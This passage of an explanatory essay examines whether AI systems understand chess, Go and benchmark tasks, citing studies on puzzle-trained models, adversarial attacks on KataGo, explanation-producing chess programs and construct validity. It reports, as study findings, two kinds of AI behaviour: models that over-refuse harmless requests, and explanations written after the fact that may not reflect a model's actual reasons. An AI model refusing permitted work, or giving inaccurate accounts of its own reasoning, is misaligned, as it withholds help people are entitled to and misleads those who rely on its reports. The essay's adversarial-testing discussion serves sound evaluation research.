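|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 13.4 million | 84.6% | 74.5% | 99.5% |
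| KinGPT, puzzles only | 13.3 million | 81.7% | 71.9% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 54,681 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT | mixed chess text | 27.9% | 16.1% | 83.7% |

(The figures for right moves and solved puzzles are midpoints of confidence intervals, which lie slightly closer to 50 percent than the raw scores. The best KinGPT found about 510 of the 600 moves and ChessGPT about 166.)

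KinGPT found three times as many right moves as a model 120 times its size. It also averaged 70.3 percent on 20 puzzle themes such as forks and pins, compared with 53.6 percent for C1-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The two models were not tested on the same puzzles, because C1-4B's makers had not released theirs.

Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. The results support part of this. KinGPT scored 85 percent after training only on puzzles, so a score that high is weak evidence that a model understands anything about chess beyond puzzles. But KinGPT's score doesn't show how ChessGPT or C1-4B found their right answers.

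It is also unclear whether KinGPT lacks understanding of the puzzles themselves. Tang removed the test positions from the training data, so KinGPT can't have recalled the answers from training. It must have learned patterns that carry over to new positions, and a pattern that reliably identifies mating moves probably involves some of what makes them mate, such as the king's lack of escape squares. That would be a very narrow kind of functional understanding.

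However, the test doesn't require much transfer. The new positions come from the same database as the training positions, and each contains a win. An experimenter could add a defender that spoils the mate and see whether KinGPT still plays the sacrifice. Tang says KinGPT can only do puzzles, which is plausible, but reports no results from games or ordinary positions to support this.

The version that learned from engine games is a weak test of transfer from games to puzzles, although it found only about ten of the 600 moves. It had 244 times fewer positions to learn from than the puzzle version, and most of its answers were not legal moves. If an example takes about 70 characters, the game version went through its positions about 6,500 times in training, compared with about 500 times for the puzzle version. So much repetition encourages a network to memorize. Tang accepts that this failure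 doesn't refute other models that learned from far more game positions. Training another version on 54,681 puzzle positions would have shown how much of the failure came from the amount of data and how much from the kind.

Outside help can also raise a score. RedPajama, the general language model on which ChessGPT is based, found 1.2 percent of the moves. When Tang added a checker that rejected illegal and weak moves, listed legal alternatives, and allowed up to ten attempts, the score rose to 21.2 percent. Ten unaided attempts raised it only to 2.0 percent. But picking ten different moves at random from 32 legal ones would include a single right move 31 percent of the time, so the improvement is better evidence of the checker's effect than of RedPajama's ability.

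David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) had already run a closer test of understanding in *DeepChess*. They trained a network to pick out which of two positions came from a game that White won, then gave it pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which had a certain feature, such as a safer king or a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). They report that the network had learned every feature they tried, but give no counts. Even a perfect result would show only that the network responds to passed pawns. To test whether it grasps why they matter, David and colleagues would have needed some pairs in which the passed pawn is worthless.

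### Rings of stones in Go

An opponent that searches for a program's worst positions is a much harder test of transfer. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could get the output of a copy of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's internals.

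The first attacker won on a technicality by leading KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. We can infer little from that loss about KataGo's understanding of the board. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it.

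KataGo's search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. With 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped, but at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

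The attacker loses to amateurs. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the method from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 percent of the time. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose to a person or a program.

Positions with such rings rarely occur in master games, so an agreement rate would not have revealed the problem. The rule for capturing a group is the same whatever its shape, so a player who judges groups by what makes them safe or unsafe should notice when a ring is in danger. KataGo evidently relied partly on something that usually accompanies safety. Its developer suggested that the network had learned a local way of judging groups that fails on large rings.

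A fair objection is that any player could lose to an opponent who can search for weaknesses indefinitely. KataGo's network also stayed fixed, whereas a person who had lost a ring of stones would be on guard in the next game. The attempts to repair KataGo gave it a chance to learn, so they are better evidence than the original defeat.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer began some of its training games from ring positions. The old attacker soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47 percent of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later networks and two fixes of their own. One fix alternated nine rounds of attack and defense, and the other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which is less tied to local patterns.

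| Repair | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers still used rings, which differed in size or in the shape of the group inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against one version about as easily as another. The repaired networks handled the rings they had trained on but not new variants, even though their training included many games in which a ring decided the result. They seem to have learned which rings are dangerous without learning why. The repairs did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, for example, an attacker with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing budget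 won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

One new attacker exploited the rule against repeating an earlier position instead of using rings. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, describes how KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then tries to capture back, but the rule forbids it, and a group that the attacker had seemed certain to lose survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, so missing information does not explain the mistake. This attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

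KataGo is still a strong player in normal games. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, but was not confident he could do so consistently. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) says that a month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing dumb, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. What Ke described resembles the ring attack, but his remark isn't a test of current versions, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it is uncertain whether KataGo still has the weakness. The 2022 version had it, even though it played ordinary positions better than any human expert.

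### Separating the skills behind a move

KataGo's gap was confined to a few unusual shapes. In language models, whole skills can come apart. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, wrote 3,500 questions of five types, roughly in the order in which people learn chess:

| Type | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List the legal moves, or work out the position after several moves |
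| Motifs | 600 | Find the pins or forks |
| Short tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
| Position judgment | 500 | Pick the engine's score from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Pick the one comment out of four that fits the position |

Only the short tactics questions resemble classic test positions. GPT-5, the best of the models tested, answered 79.3 percent of all questions correctly when it reasoned at length, including 97 percent of the structural ones. On position judgment it scored 40 percent, or 25 percent after correcting for the 20 percent expected from guessing. A model can therefore answer questions about how the pieces move almost perfectly and still be poor at judging how good a position is.

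The 40 percent accuracy probably makes GPT-5's judgment look worse than it was. The options are −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 hundredths of a pawn. If the engine's score is near 400, answers of 200 and −400 are both marked wrong, although only −400 gets the winning side wrong. Wen and colleagues should have reported how far off the wrong answers were.

GPT-5 sometimes misread the position and invented pieces that weren't there. Scores rose considerably when the questions included a list of the pieces and their squares, so some wrong answers were failures to read the notation more than failures at chess. In other cases, GPT-5's analysis was sound, but it then gave a different move from the one the analysis supported. An answer key gives no credit for that analysis, as with the network that discarded winning moves.

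### Reasons that hold on new boards

ChessQA's semantic questions only require a model to choose among comments that people wrote. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked models to produce their own reason in a form that a computer can check. They took 100 positions from master games where Stockfish 18 moderately preferred one move to another. Stockfish then played on from both moves, producing some boards where the advantage remained and others where it was gone.

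A model saw eight boards, four with the advantage and four without it. It then had to name a motif, such as a trapped bishop, and write it as a short computer function that returns true or false for any board. A good motif is true on the boards with the advantage and false on the rest.

Press and Golubev tested each motif on 24 boards that the model hadn't seen. Eight followed the good move and kept the advantage, and eight followed the weaker move. The last eight, called nearby negatives, began with the good move and a sensible continuation, but then included a later mistake that threw the advantage away. The motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. Three made-up results show why they did not use the average:

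| Motif | Advantage kept | After the weaker move | Nearby negatives | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True on every board | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 33% | 0% |
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 67% | 0% |
| One error in each group | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The pawn on d6 perfectly separates the two moves but has nothing to do with the advantage, since the pawn remains when the advantage is gone. The nearby negatives reveal this, just as paired positions reveal a crude rule for choosing moves.

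Press and Golubev first asked eight language models for motifs directly. They then used their own method, BinProp, in which a model proposes one motif at a time for 100 rounds. A program checks each motif on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps the motif if it is true noticeably more often in the winning positions and doesn't largely duplicate another motif. Being ahead in material, for instance, is true of 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks motifs that are useful in general and fit the example boards well.

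| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 10.2% | 17.4% |

Many of the direct answers were as shallow as the example of the pawn on d6. One motif from Opus 5 required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. There were exceptions, such as a motif from GPT-5.5 that scored 87.5 percent and required an advanced white bishop to attack a square next to Black's king.

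BinProp's gains show that the models can put useful chess ideas into words when the bad ones are filtered out. This doesn't mean the models had understood the moves all along, since BinProp gives a model 100 rounds of feedback from positions that Stockfish has scored, while a direct question gives it eight boards. Some of the remaining motifs are also poor explanations. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combine several ideas, so the same motif can be true because of a weak pawn on one board and an exposed king on another.

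All eight models scored lower than random guessing would, with or without BinProp. A function that returned true or false at random on each new board would get about half of each group right, but its lowest score across three groups of eight boards would average 2.8, or 35 percent. The models can do worse than random because the boards in a group resemble each other, so a motif that is wrong about one nearby negative is often wrong about all of them. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but 29.6 percent doesn't mean that Fable 5 could explain three moves in ten.

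Some evidence suggests that the score measures chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple evaluation functions out of ten motifs each, and those with higher-scoring motifs agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better (correlation 0.66). They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, so expert opinion is no more reliable as a standard for judging explanations than it was for judging moves.

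The models in this study were explaining Stockfish's preference, and Press and Golubev say that the score doesn't test whether a motif matches what happened inside the engine. A good motif is thus evidence that the model found something associated with the advantage, even though Stockfish chose the move.

### A grandmaster-level program that explains its moves

De Groot's players explained their own choices, and so does a recent program called QUEEN. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe it in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a small language model to a Leela Chess Zero network so that the language model can use the network's internal activity as it writes. QUEEN names a move, predicts the moves that will follow, and gives reasons for its choice in prose.

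QUEEN first learned from explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then from improved versions of its own. In each round, it explained the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position. Bhaskar and colleagues discarded the merged explanation if it changed the predicted line to one that Stockfish rated lower.

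Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated Elo rating from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. The estimate comes from 32 games and could easily be off by 100 points, but QUEEN's lead over general language models is much larger than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

The predicted lines allow a check on the reasons, because in a tactical puzzle the line is most of the reason for the move. On 1,000 puzzles, Bhaskar and colleagues counted how often the first move was free of mistakes and how often the whole line was. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

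| Program | First move sound | Whole line sound | Sound first moves with a flawed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5% | 35.6% | 33% |

General language models have evidently become much better at tactics since ChessQA, where the average run solved 17.4 percent of the short tactics, though the two tests differ. But a quarter of QUEEN's sound first moves came with a line that contains a mistake. Some of these mistakes may come late, after the point of the move is clear. In other cases, QUEEN chose a good move but gave a bad reason for it.

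GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN received 4.45 for fluency but only 2.76 for its use of chess concepts, partly because it sometimes described motifs that weren't on the board. C1-4B received 4.94 for fluency although it had lost all 32 of its games, so fluent prose is no sign of good chess. The marks for concepts are less trustworthy, because GPT-5.6 Sol also graded its own explanations and gave them the highest mark.

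Even a correct explanation of a move may not describe what caused QUEEN to choose it. QUEEN might copy the move that Leela's network prefers and then write a plausible explanation for it. To check for this, Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions that each had at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose Leela's preferred move in 46.2 percent of them. They rightly concluded that QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela, but their test can't detect whether QUEEN chose its own move for reasons that never appear in the text and explained it afterwards.

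Two of their other experiments suggest that the prose in QUEEN's explanations has little to do with how well it plays. In one, they replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and repeated the first stage of training. The share of tactical puzzles on which the program's first move was sound fell from 73.9 to 9.7 percent, so at that stage most of the skill came from Leela's network. In the other, they trained a version whose first explanations came from fill-in templates instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was rated higher than QUEEN at each of the first four stages, with 2497 to QUEEN's 2346 at the fourth. If better-written reasons led to better moves, this version should have played worse.

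Tang cites similar evidence from an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained models on wrong or incoherent reasoning steps and found that the models' final answers were at least as accurate as before. Tang also notes that C1-4B's training rewarded it for the right move without checking whether its reasoning was correct. That reward would not discourage a model from writing reasons that play no part in its choice.

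An experimenter could test whether QUEEN's stated reasons affect its moves by changing those reasons. Suppose it recommends a knight sacrifice and predicts that Black must take the knight. The experimenter could edit the explanation to give Black a good way to decline, then let QUEEN finish the explanation and give its move again. If it still recommends the sacrifice, the prediction probably didn't cause the recommendation. The experimenter could instead change the position, adding a piece that actually gives Black a good way to decline. If QUEEN chose the sacrifice for the reason it gave, it should then look for another move.

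Press and Golubev's motifs would allow the same test on a larger scale. QUEEN would have to give the reason for its move as a function that returns true or false for any board. The experimenter could then collect new positions where the function is true and others where it is false, and see whether QUEEN's choices change accordingly. Passing this test would not depend on how fluently a program writes.

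## What does a benchmark that rewards matching human answers show?

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems in mathematics, medicine and many other subjects besides games. Most benchmarks work like a set of test positions, because a system scores by giving the answer in the key. The more likely a system was to give the right answer without understanding, the less that answer supports the claim that it understands.

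### The value of a right answer

Let U be the hypothesis that a program functionally understands the positions in a test, and let R be a rival explanation of its answers, such as guessing. By Bayes' rule, a right answer changes the odds between them as follows:

odds of U to R afterwards = odds beforehand × P(right | U) / P(right | R)

Here P(right | U) is the probability of a right answer if the program understands, and P(right | R) is the probability if the rival explanation is true. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

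Suppose a program that understands is right 90 percent of the time, and a guesser choosing among three plausible moves is right 33 percent of the time. Each right answer multiplies the odds that the program understands rather than guesses by 0.90 / 0.333, or 2.7, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.667, or 0.15. Nine right answers and one wrong one therefore multiply the odds by 2.7⁹ × 0.15, or about 1,100. If guessing initially seemed a hundred times more likely than understanding, understanding should now seem about eleven times more likely than guessing.

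Now suppose that the rival is a program that searches deeply and is also right 90 percent of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.90, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.10 / 0.10. Both ratios equal 1, so a thousand more problems of this kind would measure the program's score precisely without changing the odds.

To change the odds, a tester has to find items on which the rival would probably fail. The percentages in this table are made up, but they show how much the choice of items matters:

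| Item | Rival explanation | Chance of success with understanding | Chance of success under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Effect of five successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem | Guess among three moves | 90% | 33% | 2.7 | × 143 |
| Ordinary problem | Deep search | 90% | 90% | 1 | × 1 |
| Problem beyond the search's reach | Deep search | 90% | 30% | 3 | × 243 |
| Paired positions, both right | Crude rule | 81% | 5% | 16.2 | × 1.1 million |

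A crude rule that plays the same move in both paired positions gets exactly one right, and the 5 percent allows for occasional departures from the rule. The same rule might solve 90 percent of ordinary problems, where its likelihood ratio would be 1. Pairs also expose a program that relies on deep search if the difference between the positions matters only beyond its search depth.

A position can separate search from understanding only if the search is likely to choose the wrong move. In the 1929 fortress study, all eleven programs found the first move without seeing the draw, so that position would not have separated the two.

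The calculation also depends on which hypotheses the tester compares. By the numbers above, BKG's score of 34.5 out of 74 on Holland's problems overwhelmingly favors guessing, because a program that is right 90 percent of the time would almost never score so low. Yet BKG scored higher than a guesser would be expected to. Neither hypothesis fits the whole test because BKG apparently understood some kinds of problem and not others, so a tester would have to compare the hypotheses separately for each kind.

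Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each answer is independent of the others once we know how the program works. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser who answers the same five-choice question ten times has about one chance in ten million of being right all ten times. Repeating a question quickly rules out guessing, but a model that has memorized the answer will also be right every time, so repetition can't distinguish memorization from understanding.

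### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to infer it from answers to questions. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

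*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for a test's validity. A test has content validity if it covers the whole quality it is meant to measure, not just the part that is easy to test. It has criterion validity if its scores correlate with an outside measure of that quality. Scores should also agree with tests of related qualities (convergent evidence) but not with tests of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence). The Bratko-Kopec test had some criterion validity, since it ranked four programs in the same order as their game ratings did. Its discriminant evidence was poor, because a program that knew nothing about pawn structure solved seven of the twelve lever positions.

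Benchmarks for language models have similar gaps. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant questions, 61.6 percent concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 percent concerned the reliability of its performance. None concerned self-replication or evading human oversight.

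For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. In 81.3 percent of the articles, the benchmark scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. Only 32.4 percent of the articles compared models with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

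One of their examples shows how a benchmark can mislead even if every answer in its key is right. The AIME, a mathematics competition for students, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems wouldn't predict how well it does on problems with larger numbers.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this review that the lack of evidence makes many benchmarks largely useless. That goes too far, because a benchmark may measure the right thing even if its makers offered no evidence that it does, and other researchers can check.

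Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks on which scores hardly differed between models or depended on the format of the answers. If a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning, it should rank models much as other reasoning benchmarks do, and less like knowledge benchmarks. But rankings often agreed as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as they did within each group.

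BBQ is often the only social bias benchmark that companies report for new models, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly.

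When Desai and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two benchmarks would rank models, whether the benchmarks shared a scoring format counted about twice as much as whether they tested the same concept.

They also found that benchmarks separate one pair of concepts well. Some benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. Researchers had introduced the tests of harmless requests because a model that refused everything would get full marks on the harmful ones. The two kinds of request work like paired positions, which look alike but have different right answers.

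Desai and colleagues did not adjust for general ability. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) points out that without this adjustment any two benchmarks will correlate, because strong models do well on almost everything. The results therefore don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in a language model, but they do mean that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

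### Right definitions, wrong examples

A short exam is usually enough to tell whether a person understands a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

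"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant statement or example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on S but disagrees with it somewhere else. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

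Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stronger than necessary. Models could have completely different misunderstandings, and the exam would still work if each one led to at least one wrong answer on it, but that would have to be checked.

To check, they had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. For each concept a model defined correctly, they had it judge whether examples fit the concept, produce examples under constraints, and edit examples to fit the concept or violate it. The models misjudged about 28 percent of the examples and failed 40 percent of the time on each of the other two tasks. A guesser would misjudge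 half the examples, so they doubled the error rate for judging to make 1 equal to chance, and reported it as 0.55.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then identified the word as not rhyming. A model trained on thousands of definitions may be able to reproduce one even if it can't apply the concept. If so, a correct definition is very weak evidence that the model can apply it.

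*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions to pass exams, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people. Both objections are fair. Without knowing how often people fail after giving a correct definition, we can't tell how unusual a 40 percent failure rate is. The post puts the human rate below 20 to 30 percent, but this is a guess. It also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers and halves all the failure rates, although the researchers had doubled only the one for judging.

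Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a longer exam, which required several correct judgments as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. However, a model counted as understanding the concept only if it got all ten right, and a model that is right 90 percent of the time would do that in 35 percent of attempts.

In another of their experiments, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. This test needs no answer key or comparison with people. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases and o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent. A model could pass by consistently applying a wrong rule, so passing isn't enough to show understanding, but a model that often fails can't have a firm grasp of the concept.

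### Right answers from unintended rules

Abstract puzzles make it easier to compare a model's answer with its reason for giving it. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of colored-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set of 480 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. GPT-4 solved 25 percent of them, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

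In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave these puzzles to three newer models and had them state the rule along with the answer. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fit the examples, or wrong. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to pick the color in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colors as numbers, took the numbers that occurred least often and picked the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer.

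The models solved the puzzles both as text, with numbers for colors, and as pictures. These results are for models that could also run Python code:

| Model | Right answers, text | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule | Right answers, pictures | Intended rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

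People, who saw pictures, solved 73 percent on their first try, and about 7 percent of their right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 received text, it had a slightly higher agreement rate than people but found the intended rule less often. When the models received pictures, the agreement rate understated what they had worked out, as it did for the Leela network that computed winning moves and discarded them.

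The true gap could be a good deal smaller than the 20 points between 27 and 7 percent, because for about 19 percent of people's right answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, the human figure would be 26 percent. But that is unlikely, and people's rules also mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did.

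Beger and colleagues also accept that people might use the same shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of colors, which nobody has tested. Using an unintended rule that fits every example isn't exactly a mistake, since the puzzle doesn't rule it out. But if a model used such a rule, it would be a mistake to infer from its answer that it has a concept such as "middle".

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran a test similar to the Potemkin test on newer models, using 400 ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge five pairs of grids, produce a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a starting grid. Two models with very different agreement rates did about equally well on this broader test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88 percent of the ordinary puzzles but completed all five tasks for only 38 percent. Kimi K2.5 solved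 63 percent and completed all five tasks for 39 percent.

Some of the drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 percent of the time if the tasks were independent. To allow for this, Beger and colleagues compared five different tasks with five attempts at the same kind of task, using GPT-5.4 and 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything once. The model failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with different tasks and 20.2 percent of trials with repeated ones. Without the task of producing a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Most failures in this experiment therefore came from unreliability that any repeated test would have revealed, and there is little sign of a separate gap between knowing a rule and using it.

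They also report that when a model's program was correct and its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed by definition here, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. It would be more useful to know how often models with a correct program fail the other tasks.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, measured reliability on 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, got at least one grid right in 93 percent of the puzzles and all ten right in 23 percent. Its average accuracy was 63.5 percent. If its errors had fallen at random across the grids, it would have gotten all ten right in about 1 percent of the puzzles. It had apparently mastered some of the rules but not others, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

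### What agreement tests are good for

Agreement tests are cheap, and anyone can repeat them. Kearns adds that their clear scores help policymakers see how well current models do and help researchers see what still needs work. Many benchmarks also test the same ability, so faults that differ between them, such as occasional errors in the answer key, should partly average out. But if every mathematics benchmark rewards memory of published problems, the average will too. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

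The best argument for agreement tests is that they often predict performance. Kearns estimated models' underlying abilities from their sizes and public leaderboard scores, then used the estimates to predict scores on held-out tasks more accurately than an existing method did. Mancoridis and colleagues agree that a model scoring 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about the same on other questions from that source. On Mondorf and colleagues' new puzzles, average accuracy fell to 31 percent, from 54 percent on the old set, but the models ranked in a similar order.

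Agreement with human answers on a benchmark may be enough for someone choosing a model to answer similar questions. It is less useful to someone who will rely on the model in unusual cases. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly, treating its scores as a measure of performance rather than underlying competence.

### Do programs face a stricter standard than people?

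Schools and professions certify people with exams much like these benchmarks, but it can be fair to demand more of a program because the same answer can be weaker evidence of understanding. Suppose that 95 percent of students who understand a concept can define it, and that 5 percent of those who don't understand it can too. A correct definition then multiplies the odds that a student understands the concept by 19. If 95 percent of language models that understand the concept could define it, but so could 90 percent of those that don't, a correct definition would multiply the odds by only 1.06.

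If students may have seen the exam questions in advance, a careful examiner writes new ones, because a good score on the old ones no longer means much. Evidence about how a program learned can similarly make explanations other than understanding less likely. For example, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so imitation is a less likely explanation when its moves match those of human experts.

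The complaint is justified when researchers treat a program's failures as proof that it doesn't understand, without finding out how often people fail. For PotARCin, Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, and no model completed all five tasks on more than 8 percent of them. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, but they report no human results on the five tasks, so we don't know how far the models' low scores are below people's. De Groot's players also sometimes chose a good move for the wrong reasons, and nobody concluded that they didn't understand chess.

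It would also be unfair to assume that a program is memorizing or searching just because it is a program. Someone who proposes a rival explanation should be able to say which items the program would get wrong if that explanation were true.

### Building a better benchmark

A benchmark should contain questions that aren't in the model's training data, as Tang's test of KinGPT did, because a model may memorize answers it was trained on. New questions should also be about as hard as the old ones, or a lower score will be hard to interpret. ConceptARC had been public since 2023, so models may have scored lower on Mondorf and colleagues' new puzzles because they had memorized some of the old ones. But the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the answer usually appears as stripes across the original grid instead of as separate bars.

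Testers should report a chance baseline to show how much of a score guessing would explain. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that most models leaned toward "yes" or "no" whatever the question, and that only 9 of 29 did better than a random baseline. Testers should also report how simple strategies score. On PotARCin's 50 new puzzles, a model that called every pair of grids invalid would pass the judging task 16 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it 19 percent of the time and MiniMax M2.5 14 percent.

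Paired items expose crude rules if the tester scores each pair as a unit. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same logic problem in two ways and records how often a model gets both right (R), both wrong (D) or exactly one right (U). Average accuracy is R + U/2. A model with R = 0.7 and D = 0.3 is 70 percent accurate, and so is a model with R = 0.4 and U = 0.6, whose answers often depend on the presentation. Some pairs should also have different right answers, because a model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent.

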